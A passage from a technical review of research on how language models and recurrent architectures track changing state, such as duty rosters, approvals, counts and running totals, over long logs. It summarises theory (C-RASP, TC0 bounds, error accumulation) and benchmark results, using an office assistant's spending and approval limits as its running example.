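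They trace the problem to two operations. One is going to an arbitrary position, as the model must when it looks for message 37. To repair this, they give every entry its own label, which they call a signpost token, so that the model can match labels instead of computing positions. The other is finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Here the repair is to record each change with its old and new value, and to write an entry only when the value really changes. If $\mathrm{in}(v)$ counts the changes to value $v$ and $\mathrm{out}(v)$ counts the changes away from it, then

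$$\mathrm{in}(v) - \mathrm{out}(v) = [\,v \text{ is the current value}\,] - [\,v \text{ was the first value}\,],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a file starts without approval, and the log holds two entries "none → approved" and one entry "approved → none". The difference is 1, so the approval is valid. The model only has to count, and no longer needs to know which entry came last.

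Kraus and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can generalise on anything a Turing machine computes, using a text whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. A real model would need only as many signposts as fit in its context window. In their experiments, small transformers with 25 million parameters learned to track five items through up to 30 rearrangements. Signposts kept them accurate up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording value changes improved the results further. On parity, recording changes worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed.

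Limits that allow a value to change back may therefore be harder to learn than their place in TC0 suggests. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), by Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, sorts tracking problems by how a program would use its variables. In the easiest tier, the program sets each variable once, as when a revocation is final. In the second, it can overwrite them, as when managers grant and withdraw approvals. In the third, a new value can depend on the old one, and the fourth includes everything a finite automaton can track. The paper proves that part of the second tier falls outside the class of problems on which transformers are thought to generalise. None of the pretrained models it tested robustly solved the third tier.

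*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) reports better results for some current models on a simpler task. Each document puts five people in five rooms, then lists swaps in numbered lines of the form "X and Y swapped rooms". This is the roster problem with signposts already in place. With 1,000 swaps and no tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named every room correctly in all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 did so in four, Grok 4.7 in one, and four other models in none. Sonnet's median reasoning length was 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap in both cases, which is the linear growth the theorem requires.

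Visible reasoning helped the open model Qwen3.8-27B track rearrangements, but its accuracy fell on the longest sequences. On sequences of two rearrangements, it was right in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 with it. With reasoning, it tracked every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements correctly, but only 6 of 8 sequences of 128 and 1 of 4 sequences of 256.

Some apparent tracking failures occur because the model runs out of output tokens before it finishes. Lee ran part of the Petty benchmark with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. On third-tier problems in long inputs, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30, and all 13 of its failures hit the limit. GPT-6 Sol solved 1 of 30 but hit the limit only twice, so the limit doesn't explain most of its errors. Raising the limit fourfold and asking for more effort brought its score to 4.

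### State that climbs the layers

Mozer and colleagues regard written reasoning as a workaround for a flaw in the architecture. Within a forward pass, a deep layer can't send anything back to a shallow one, so if the model computes $s_{t-1}$ in some layer, it can compute $s_t$ only in a higher one. Each update therefore moves the state to a higher layer, and after enough updates it reaches the top of the network.

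The state can become hard to use well before that. In one of their examples, a man takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model interprets "bank" as a riverbank only in its deeper layers. When a later question is about an ATM, the shallow layers processing it can't access that conclusion, so they start from the more common meaning of "bank" and the model answers wrongly. Writing the conclusion as a token would bring it back to the bottom layer. Mozer and colleagues call this "a cop out" for inferences that people make without thinking, because it uses computation and fills the context.

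They also acknowledge exceptions. When updates can be grouped, as swaps can, the required depth grows only logarithmically with the number of updates. And a transformer can often reread its inputs instead of maintaining a state, so it could check a spending cap that way. The objection about token use also matters less for an office assistant, since 30 tokens per swap is small compared with the length of the emails it already reads.

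Running the same layers several times before producing a token adds depth without adding parameters. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer, looped $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, can combine $n$ elements of any finite group, including $S_5$. They also proved that $m$ loops can reproduce $m$ steps of chain of thought without writing them out. When they trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers, one layer got 0% of the sums right, one layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and an ordinary 12-layer model got 100%.

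The number of loops has to grow with the log, though. A model that always runs four loops has a fixed depth, so the TC0 limit still applies. Mozer and colleagues similarly argue that looping adds more layers, but the state still has to move up through them.

### Recurrent layers that can represent a swap

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a vector $h$ from one token to the next and updates it each time, so it gains a sequential step with every token. Classical RNNs can track any finite automaton. They are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before. State-space models such as Mamba avoid the wait with a simpler update:

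$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i.$$

Expanded, $h_i$ is a sum of inputs multiplied by products of the matrices $A_i$, and hardware can compute those products in parallel. The structure that allows this also limits what the models can compute. Merrill and colleagues proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the common designs stay within TC0. In the earlier model S4, $A$ is the same at every step, so the products are powers of one matrix. Mamba's $A_i$ depends on the input but is diagonal, so it only rescales each entry of $h$ separately. The product of diagonal matrices is the same in any order, but the result of a series of swaps can depend on their order. Shallow circuits can compute both kinds of matrix product, so under the usual assumption neither model can follow the duty slot at every length.

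Merrill and colleagues describe two ways to remove the limit. One is to apply a nonlinear function to $h$ at every step, which turns the model back into a classical RNN and makes it hard to parallelise. The other is to make $A_i$ a full matrix that depends on the input, which keeps training parallel. In their experiments, one layer with either change learned to combine rearrangements of five items, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences.

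Newer designs use a cheaper version of the second idea. DeltaNet multiplies its state by $I - \beta k k^\top$, where the model chooses the unit vector $k$ and the number $\beta$ for each token. For two slots, take $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ give

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix blends the contents of the two slots, and the second swaps them. The original design keeps $\beta$ below 1. Allowing values up to 2 gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, so it can reverse a direction. This takes DeltaNet outside TC0 under the usual assumption. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this extension and notes that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 don't. A recurrent model can therefore still lack the operation that the roster needs.

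Recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory, so they can't keep every approval in a long log, whereas attention can look back at the original entries. The approval rule needs both state tracking and recall, because the assistant has to work out who is on duty and then find what that person wrote. Merrill, Li and colleagues study a formal version of this task, in which a log of swaps determines which entry of a long list the model has to read. They prove that a hybrid with both kinds of layer can solve it at every length and that neither kind can alone, again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1 for the transformer. Small models trained on the task showed the same pattern. Their 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo Hybrid, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. But expressive power hasn't yet produced dependable tracking at full scale, since open hybrids were among the pretrained models that failed the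 third tier of the Petty benchmark.

### Errors that never fade

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) offers one explanation for the gap. The argument covers every model whose update is affine, meaning it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector. Mamba and DeltaNet are examples.

Suppose the vectors $c$ and $c'$ stand for two different rosters, and two managers trade slots and then trade back. The combined update $F(h) = Ah + b$ has to return each roster to itself, so $Ac + b = c$ and $Ac' + b = c'$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

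$$A(c - c') = c - c'.$$

The matrix leaves every difference between rosters unchanged, so it also preserves an error $\delta$ that points from one roster towards another, giving $F(c+\delta) = c+\delta$. An affine model that tracks perfectly therefore can't correct such an error. A nonlinear update can, because it can make $c$ a fixed point that attracts nearby vectors.

Trained models make a small error at each step, and in an affine model these errors add up. If they shift the state in a consistent direction by $\eta$ per step, and the two closest states are a distance $M$ apart in the output layer's readout, the model begins to confuse states after roughly $M/(2\eta)$ steps. Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 rearrangements of three items, then recorded the longest test sequence, up to 1,000 rearrangements, on which accuracy stayed at or above 90%.

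| Model | Update | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | did not learn | did not learn |
| Mamba-3 | affine | did not learn | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | affine | did not learn | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 400 | 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 500 | 1,000 |
| Classical RNN (tanh) | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The token-gated RNN shows that an affine model can stay accurate over a long run if its errors are small enough. The models tested are also small and trained on one task, and the permutations of three items form a solvable group, so the TC0 bound doesn't explain their failure. But the result means that a recurrent model can have the right operation, pass every test at its training length, and still lose track of the roster later in the run.

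Written reasoning avoids this kind of drift. Each written name is one of a fixed set of tokens, so small numerical errors disappear whenever the model writes a line. But if the model writes a wrong name, the error carries over into every later line.

### A model that reads and a register that composes

Lee's exact-state layer uses ordinary software instead of the network to compose events. A frozen language model reads each event and outputs the change it made to the state, and the software applies these changes in order. For the roster, the software keeps a register that stores the current arrangement as an integer from 1 to 120 and looks up each update in a 120 × 120 table. The register uses no rounded numbers, so rounding errors can't accumulate. It is a form of external state because it sits outside the model's context.

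Lee tested two ways of reading. Where the model runs on the user's own hardware, a small trained selector reads each event from the activations of a middle layer, and one pass covers the whole input. With a model of 0.8 billion parameters, the selector read every event correctly in all 299 inputs of 43,687 events each. To pass 99% of such inputs, a reader can misread no more than about one event in four million. On a new machine the system passed 298 of 299 inputs, narrowly missing Lee's target of showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of inputs would pass. In the one failure, the selector chose the wrong answer for event 278 by a clear margin, and the register was wrong from there on, at all 43,410 positions. A larger follow-up met the target with 472 of 473. Lee has withheld the trained selectors, so outsiders can rescore the recorded runs but can't rerun this version.

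For models available only through an API, the software splits the document into chunks of 50 lines and asks the model to list the pair that swapped in each line. With this method, all seven models that Lee tested at every length solved all the room-swap documents, including models that had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning. Sonnet 5.5 was already perfectly accurate, but its median time per 1,000-swap document fell from 136 seconds to 10, and its mean cost fell from $0.33 to $0.15.

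One misread event can make every later state wrong, so the register in the selector version treats events differently depending on the selector's confidence. It applies an event as certain, applies it and marks the state as provisional, or keeps a set of possible states. In a pilot, skipping doubtful events instead cut correct final states from 80.2% to at most 1.5%. When Lee replayed 24 recorded misreadings, keeping sets of states stopped the register from ever presenting a wrong state as certain, but it could then give no certain answer at 74% to 99.7% of the positions in long inputs.

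A regular expression, a simple text-matching pattern, extracted every swap from the room-swap documents, so no language model was needed, and the whole computation took a fraction of a millisecond. A model is useful when events are described in prose, but extraction was much less reliable there. On 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task identified the recorded change in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for guessing from past frequencies. On 100 comments that stated the change explicitly, it reached 92%, compared with 85% for a hand-written parser.

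## Why do trained models lose state they could in principle compute?

A single forward pass can in principle add up payments, count reminders and find the latest approval, but only in the sense that suitable weights exist. Training selects weights that give the right answers on the training inputs, and many different sets of weights can do that while giving different answers on longer logs. A model can therefore be right on almost everything at its training length and lose track of the state on slightly longer logs. For simple kinds of state, a theory now predicts fairly well when this happens.

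### Shortcuts

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a network a shortcut if it reproduces an automaton's states on $T$ inputs with a depth that grows more slowly than $T$. Merging swaps in rounds is a correct shortcut in this sense. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length, even for rearrangements of five items. Memorisation can't explain this, since the models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible.

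Trained models start to lose state when test inputs differ from the training inputs. Suppose each "toggle" entry in a log switches a permission on or off, so the permission is on after an odd number of toggles. One transformer layer can track this. Attention counts the toggles, and the feed-forward part of the layer converts the count to "odd" or "even". But the feed-forward part has no general rule for oddness and has to learn the answer for each count separately. If each of 100 entries in a training log has a 50% chance of being a toggle, the count almost always falls between 35 and 65, so training includes practically no logs with 20 or 80 toggles.

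Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on this task fell as the share of toggles moved away from one half, and dropped sharply on longer sequences. They suggest that the models count the toggles and then look up the remainder, and their breakdown of accuracy by number of toggles supports this. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both tests. So did a transformer trained to write out each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent tokens. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the model had seen large ones, helped the ordinary transformer but didn't eliminate its errors.

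### A program for the reminder limit

C-RASP, the counting language that Kraus and colleagues used to study written reasoning, gives a more precise account of which tasks transformers still perform correctly as inputs get longer. Yang and Chiang (2024) defined the language in *Counting Like Transformers* and proved that every C-RASP program can be compiled into a standard transformer that is correct at every input length.

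A program is a list of lines, each of which computes a truth value or a whole number at every position $i$ of the input. A line can test which token is at $i$, combine truth values, count the positions up to $i$ where an earlier line is true, add or subtract counts, or compare two of them. The program's answer is the value of the last line at the last position. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, added conditions on nearby positions, such as "immediately before", and on positions that repeat at a fixed interval.

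If each reminder appears in the log as "remind" followed by the customer's name, four lines can check that Acme has received at most three:

| Line | Value at position $i$ |
|---|---|
| $B(i) := \#[j \le i,\ j = i-1]\ Q_{\text{remind}}(j)$ | 1 if the previous token is "remind", otherwise 0 |
| $R(i) := Q_{\text{Acme}}(i) \wedge (1 \le B(i))$ | True if a reminder to Acme ends here |
| $C(i) := \#[j \le i]\ R(j)$ | Number of reminders to Acme so far |
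| $L(i) := C(i) \le 3$ | True if the limit holds |

$Q_{\text{remind}}(j)$ is true if token $j$ is "remind", and 3 is shorthand for $1+1+1$. On the log "remind Acme, remind Bolt, remind Acme", $C$ ends at 2 and $L$ is true. The same four lines work for logs with twenty or twenty thousand entries.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kraus and colleagues' argument relies on a guarantee from Huang and colleagues that an idealised learner generalises on every C-RASP task. For a context of size $n$, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs up to length $n/2$. It then picks a transformer with almost the lowest complexity score of all those that reproduce these outputs perfectly. The score rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention that links distant tokens purely by their positions.

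The theorem states that, for every $n$ above some length $N_0$, the chosen transformer, fitted on inputs up to length $n/2$, is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. A C-RASP program keeps the complexity score bounded as $n$ grows, and only finitely many underlying algorithms have scores below a given bound. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input and is ruled out once $n/2$ reaches the length of that input. Since there are finitely many wrong algorithms, only correct ones remain once $n$ is large enough.

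Real training uses a sample of short inputs instead of all of them, and gradient descent may not find the simplest transformer that fits. Ordinary training also has no such complexity score, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation tends to keep the penalty on distant positions small. The theorem covers models trained from scratch with learned position embeddings or none, whereas many current language models use rotary embeddings. It also doesn't give a value for $N_0$. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work showed no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general.

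The theorem also doesn't show that a transformer must fail on tasks outside C-RASP when test inputs are only twice as long as training inputs. The evidence for such failures comes mainly from experiments.

### Toggles and latest entries

Huang and colleagues proved that two very simple tasks have no C-RASP program. The first is parity, which is equivalent to tracking whether a permission is on after a series of toggles. The second is flip-flop, in which a log mixes grants and revocations with irrelevant entries, and the permission holds if the latest grant or revocation is a grant.

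Flip-flop is the more surprising of the two, because it seems to require only looking back at earlier entries. Whether a grant is still in force depends on what came after it, but a C-RASP line can describe an entry only by what came before it. The formula for looking up an approval in a single pass compares each entry with all the later ones, and C-RASP can make such comparisons only between nearby positions.

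Transformers can represent flip-flop, as *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves. It also analyses why attention fails on long inputs, and one cause is dilution. Suppose the right entry's attention score exceeds every other entry's by a fixed margin $\Delta$. Among $n$ entries, it then receives a share

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

of the attention. With $\Delta = 5$, that is 60% of the attention among 100 entries but only 1.5% among 10,000. A margin that was comfortable in training is then far too small.

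In experiments, C-RASP has predicted well when transformers generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens from 17 regular languages and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that don't.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an exact test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They applied it to 125 languages, training models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing them on up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages with a C-RASP program. For the others, it usually collapsed soon after inputs exceeded the training length. For each language, they picked the model settings that did best on the longest inputs, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely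 to explain the failures. However, the models were small, and each learned only one language.

Their theory also shows that all the languages inside C-RASP can be built from brackets nested to a fixed depth. In the simplest case, opening and closing brackets strictly alternate. If grants and revocations always alternate, as in the log format that Kraus and colleagues proposed, counting alone gives the current state.

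Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, tested this difference on a task closer to reading an agent's log. Their models read an initial state, a list of actions and a goal, and judged whether the plan was valid. The models were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. In one domain, actions put coloured balls into bags or remove them. When a plan could add a colour only if it was absent and remove it only if it was present, the models stayed accurate on longer plans. When redundant actions were allowed and had no effect, the task contained flip-flop, and accuracy fell as plans grew.

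Another domain was the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a light on a 5 × 5 grid toggles it and its neighbours. Tracking the lights requires computing parity, and the models performed at chance. Sarrof and colleagues then gave each press a separate name for every on/off combination of the lights it affects, so pressing a corner light has eight names. With this notation, the models generalised perfectly. The name of each action now specified what it changed, much as entries do in Kraus and colleagues' format.

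### Finite logs and short programs

No office produces an infinite log, and a bound on the number of toggles puts parity back inside C-RASP. With at most $2k$ toggles, a program can list the even counts:

$$\#[\text{toggle}] = 0 \ \vee\ \#[\text{toggle}] = 2 \ \vee\ \dots\ \vee\ \#[\text{toggle}] = 2k.$$

Trained transformers still fail with limits as low as 50 toggles, although the theory seems to predict success. Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by program length. The list grows in proportion to $k$, while a test such as "more than $k$ reminders" only has to store the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ symbols. They proved that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP that cover both tasks, the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program length. This makes it polynomial in $k$ for the reminder test but possibly exponential in $k$ for bounded parity. This upper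 bound doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples, but their experiments show the same difference between the tasks.

The theory suggests that a model could learn to recognise that it is over budget more easily than it could learn to say what it has spent. To check a $500 cap, a program can count the payments of each size, multiply by repeated addition and compare the sum with $500. To state the total, it must also find the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, and this is the same kind of problem as parity. For totals below a fixed bound, the obvious program lists every possible total.

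### Which of the five limits should survive a long log?

For the office assistant, the answer depends on how the log records events as much as on the limit itself.

| Limit | C-RASP can express it if | C-RASP can't express it if |
|---|---|---|
| $500 a day | Each payment carries its date | Only midnight markers separate the days |
| Three reminders per customer | Each reminder names the customer | The count restarts whenever the customer replies |
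| No deletion without approval | Approvals are final, or grants and withdrawals strictly alternate | Managers can repeat grants and withdrawals in any order |
| Stop on revocation | Revocation is final | Notices can revoke or restore access in any order |
| Approvals from the duty manager only | Each change names the outgoing and incoming duty manager | The log records only swaps between slots |

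The midnight case is a flip-flop problem, because checking whether the assistant has spent anything today requires determining whether the latest payment came after the latest midnight marker. If payments are dated, the model can instead count those that match today's date. Sarrof and colleagues extended C-RASP with this kind of matching and proved a similar guarantee for logs that contain more objects, such as customers, than appeared in training.

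C-RASP is stricter than the circuit bound for the duty slot. If only four managers rotated, a fixed-depth transformer could track the roster, but C-RASP still couldn't express it. Tracking even two managers who keep trading one slot requires computing parity, since Ana is on duty after an even number of trades. The format in the middle column avoids this only because whoever writes the entry has already worked out who is on duty.

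Over a long log, the assistant described at the start should therefore be most reliable at tracking its reminder limit, a final revocation and, if receipts carry dates, the daily cap. It should lose track of the duty slot first. These predictions apply to models that answer without written reasoning and read tidy entries. Because they are based on small models trained on one task, they give only a likely order of difficulty for a large pretrained model, not the log length at which it will fail.

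### How models combine swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the procedures that models learn for the swap problem. They trained language models, mostly a pretrained one with 160 million parameters called Pythia, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five items. The models had to give the current arrangement after every step. Li, Guo and Andreas considered four candidate procedures:

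- apply one rearrangement per layer;
- compute everything in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three items;
- merge neighbouring rearrangements in rounds;
- work out whether the final arrangement is even or odd, then find the rest by merging.

To tell these apart, they ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. During the second run, they replaced the activations of the first $t$ tokens at one layer with those from the first run, and checked whether the model now gave the first run's answer. This shows how far information about the first rearrangement has moved towards the final token by that layer. They observed that the distance grew exponentially with depth, as it should if the model merges rearrangements in rounds. If the model applied one rearrangement per layer, the information should have advanced at a steady rate.

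Some models merged the rearrangements directly, and others first worked out whether the result was even or odd. In the second group, probes (simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activations) could detect whether the result was even or odd from early layers, and some attention heads picked out the odd rearrangements. In the first group, probes could detect this only in the last layer, if at all. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either procedure would show the matching pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses exactly that procedure.

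The procedure a model learns affects how it fails. Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly their training length and then deteriorated steeply, but those that merged directly generally stayed accurate for longer. The even-or-odd models still got that property right for a while after they began getting the arrangement wrong, but that property alone doesn't identify the duty manager. Which procedure a model learned could depend only on the order of its training data. Pythia models usually merged directly if they were pretrained and found the even-or-odd part first if they weren't, while GPT-2 models were split about equally between the two procedures. Two models with the same score at the training length can therefore fail at different points on longer logs.

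These models also had unusually detailed supervision, since training corrected them after every rearrangement. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states, transformers could fail to learn rearrangements of five items at all, while LSTMs still succeeded. Ordinary text also usually omits intermediate states, such as the new total after each payment.

### State that waits for a question

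Language models without such training seem to do something different when they read about changing situations. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a description of seven boxes and their contents, then sentences that put objects in, removed them or moved them. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning in writing.

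If a model updated a representation of the boxes as it read, the activations at the last token should reveal where every object is. In CodeLlama-13B, probes placed fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly, against about 12% for guessing. Probes that tested only whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Earlier contents of that box didn't show up in earlier layers, so the model wasn't replaying the changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that it gathers the relevant events in parallel once the question appears. They suspect that it works differently from the permutation models because the sentences name the objects outright, which lets a model retrieve them without maintaining a state.

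Retrieval of this kind has its own errors. CodeLlama marks a removed object as removed, but the mark that affects its answer is attached to the object and not to the pair of object and box. In the original test this does no harm, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new cases where it should matter:

| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
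| Two boxes hold objects with the same name, and one is removed | 56% | 27% |
| An object is removed and later put back | 62% | 1% |

The percentages are how often the model wrongly left the object out. Erasing the mark from CodeLlama's activations restored the object in about two thirds of the failures in the first case and nearly three quarters in the second, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. It helped in only 24% of the failures in the third case, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model did much better in that case, and current models are stronger than either. But the same kind of error would be serious in an office, where an assistant might treat a customer as absent from the legal no-contact list because a manager took them off the holiday no-contact list.

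An agent about to make a payment is rarely prompted for the amount it has spent that day. It reads that the supplier has confirmed the price, then writes a tool call. If models combine past events only when the text requires the result, the agent may not have computed the total by then, even though every receipt is in its context and it could add them up. Tang and colleagues suggest that leaving the question unspecified may make incomplete tracking worse, because models tend to compute only what their current goal needs.

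A correct answer to "how much have you spent?" is weak evidence that the agent considered the total when it paid, since the question may have prompted the calculation. For the same reason, requiring the agent to write the total before each payment can prompt it to calculate the total, as well as preserving the number for later.

However, the box experiments can't settle this for budgets, because their question always came last and the model couldn't know in advance which box would matter. An agent's instructions mention the budget at the start, so a model could in principle tally payments as it reads them.

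## How long can models hold an exact count or running total?

Suppose the office assistant keeps a running total and updates it after each payment. A wrong addition makes every later total wrong unless something corrects it, so the total after $n$ payments is right only if all $n$ updates were right. If each update is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a correct total is

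$$P(n) = p^n.$$

At 99% accuracy per update, that chance is 90% after 10 updates and 37% after 100, but only about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Setting $p^n$ equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the horizon, the number of updates after which the chance of a correct total has dropped to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An assistant with 99% accuracy per update has an even chance of a correct total after 69 updates. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance after 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of updates it can make before its chance falls to even, so small gains matter a lot once accuracy is high.

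A firm that relies on a spending cap wants much better than even odds that the running total stays correct. For a 99% chance of no slip in 1,000 steps, the model needs a per-step accuracy of $p = 0.99^{1/1000}$, or about one error in 100,000 steps. An even chance requires only about one error in 1,400 steps. A model that usually completes 1,000 steps without a slip may therefore still be far from dependable at that length.

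The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the assistant never corrects itself. An assistant that adds up all its receipts again can recover from an earlier error, but a long or confusing history may make later errors more likely. A total that is $2 too low can cause overspending only when the assistant comes within $2 of the cap, and a total that is too high can make it refuse payments it could have made.

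*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a test of whether compounding errors across stages alone explain a failure. The tester starts the agent from a correct checkpoint before each stage, measures its success rate $q_i$ on that stage, and multiplies the rates. If the product is 72% but uninterrupted runs succeed only 30% of the time, something about the long run itself accounts for the 42-point gap.

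Multiplying pass rates from a single set of long runs can't show whether errors are independent. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks with up to six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed all six in 16% of runs. A modest gap per segment became a large one overall. But each segment's pass rate counts only runs that passed every earlier segment, so the rates multiply to the overall completion rate whether or not errors are independent.

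### A running sum with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that involves little besides keeping a running total. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its value, add it to the total and report the result. The model has nothing to plan because the user chooses the words, and every fact it needs is in the prompt.

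Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this task without reasoning before they answered. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 1 in 22 per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect first turn.

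Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn declined. They checked each update against the model's own previous total, so earlier mistakes weren't counted again. When tested on the parts of the task separately, models were almost perfect over long runs at looking up words and at adding two unrelated numbers. When they received numbers directly and added them to a running total, accuracy slowly fell, though less than in the full task. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in maintaining the total, especially alongside the lookups, rather than in lookup or addition alone.

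To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this tendency of a model to make more mistakes after seeing its own mistakes self-conditioning. In models with over 200 billion parameters, the effect of length nearly disappeared over 100 turns, but self-conditioning remained. Self-conditioning may occur because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a transcript full of wrong totals makes another wrong total likely.

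Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they were presumably adding up the words again from the start. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason step by step didn't remove self-conditioning, and telling models to check their previous total wasn't enough either. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

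Showing Gemma 3 only its most recent turns helped, because a model can continue a running sum from the latest total. The method would be risky for an office assistant, though, which couldn't correct a wrong total once the older receipts were gone.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even the largest models tested could add up no more than six without reasoning, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Those scores date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published results from the same test for the models of late 2026. The closest newer measurements come from a study of a simpler task.

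### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models without tools to count how many times a letter appeared in a string such as "a, a, a, a". They tested each length once, starting from 1, and accepted only the exact number. They define a model's counting capacity as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model later counted a longer string correctly.

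The median counting capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the typical context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. Capacity didn't rise steadily within model families. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, Opus 4.7 about 157, and Opus 5 between 132 and 179, depending on whether reasoning was on. Counting capacity is therefore a poor guide to a model's overall capability.

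A constant error rate does not explain the failures either. Under $p^n$, accuracy declines gradually, so a model that is 80% accurate at 100 items should fall to 20% only at about 720. Measured accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over about a tenth of the model's counting capacity, or roughly 10 items for a model with a capacity of 100. Some errors were also large and regular. In one scan of Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of 47 wrong answers beyond its capacity were exactly 100 too low.

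Format also affects how far a model can count, but less overall than the choice of model does. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats, Dai and Fan attribute 77% of the variation to differences between models, 6% to format, and the rest to noise and to particular combinations of model and format.

Reasoning didn't help the typical model. Across the 77 models that the researchers could test with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. However, capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen of the models ran out of output tokens while reasoning, but quadrupling the limit raised the median change by only one item.

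In 434 of 697 incorrect attempts, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In other attempts, the model wrote out a numbered copy of the string and gave the last number in that copy as its answer. One model reached 1,000 before writing that it still needed to count the string in the prompt.

A short C-RASP program can count at any length, as the previous section explained, so these failures don't show that transformers can't count. A pretrained model may simply not have learned that program. The test also requires an exact number, whereas an agent with a limit of 40 messages only has to tell whether it has reached 40.

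### Why a purchase log is easier

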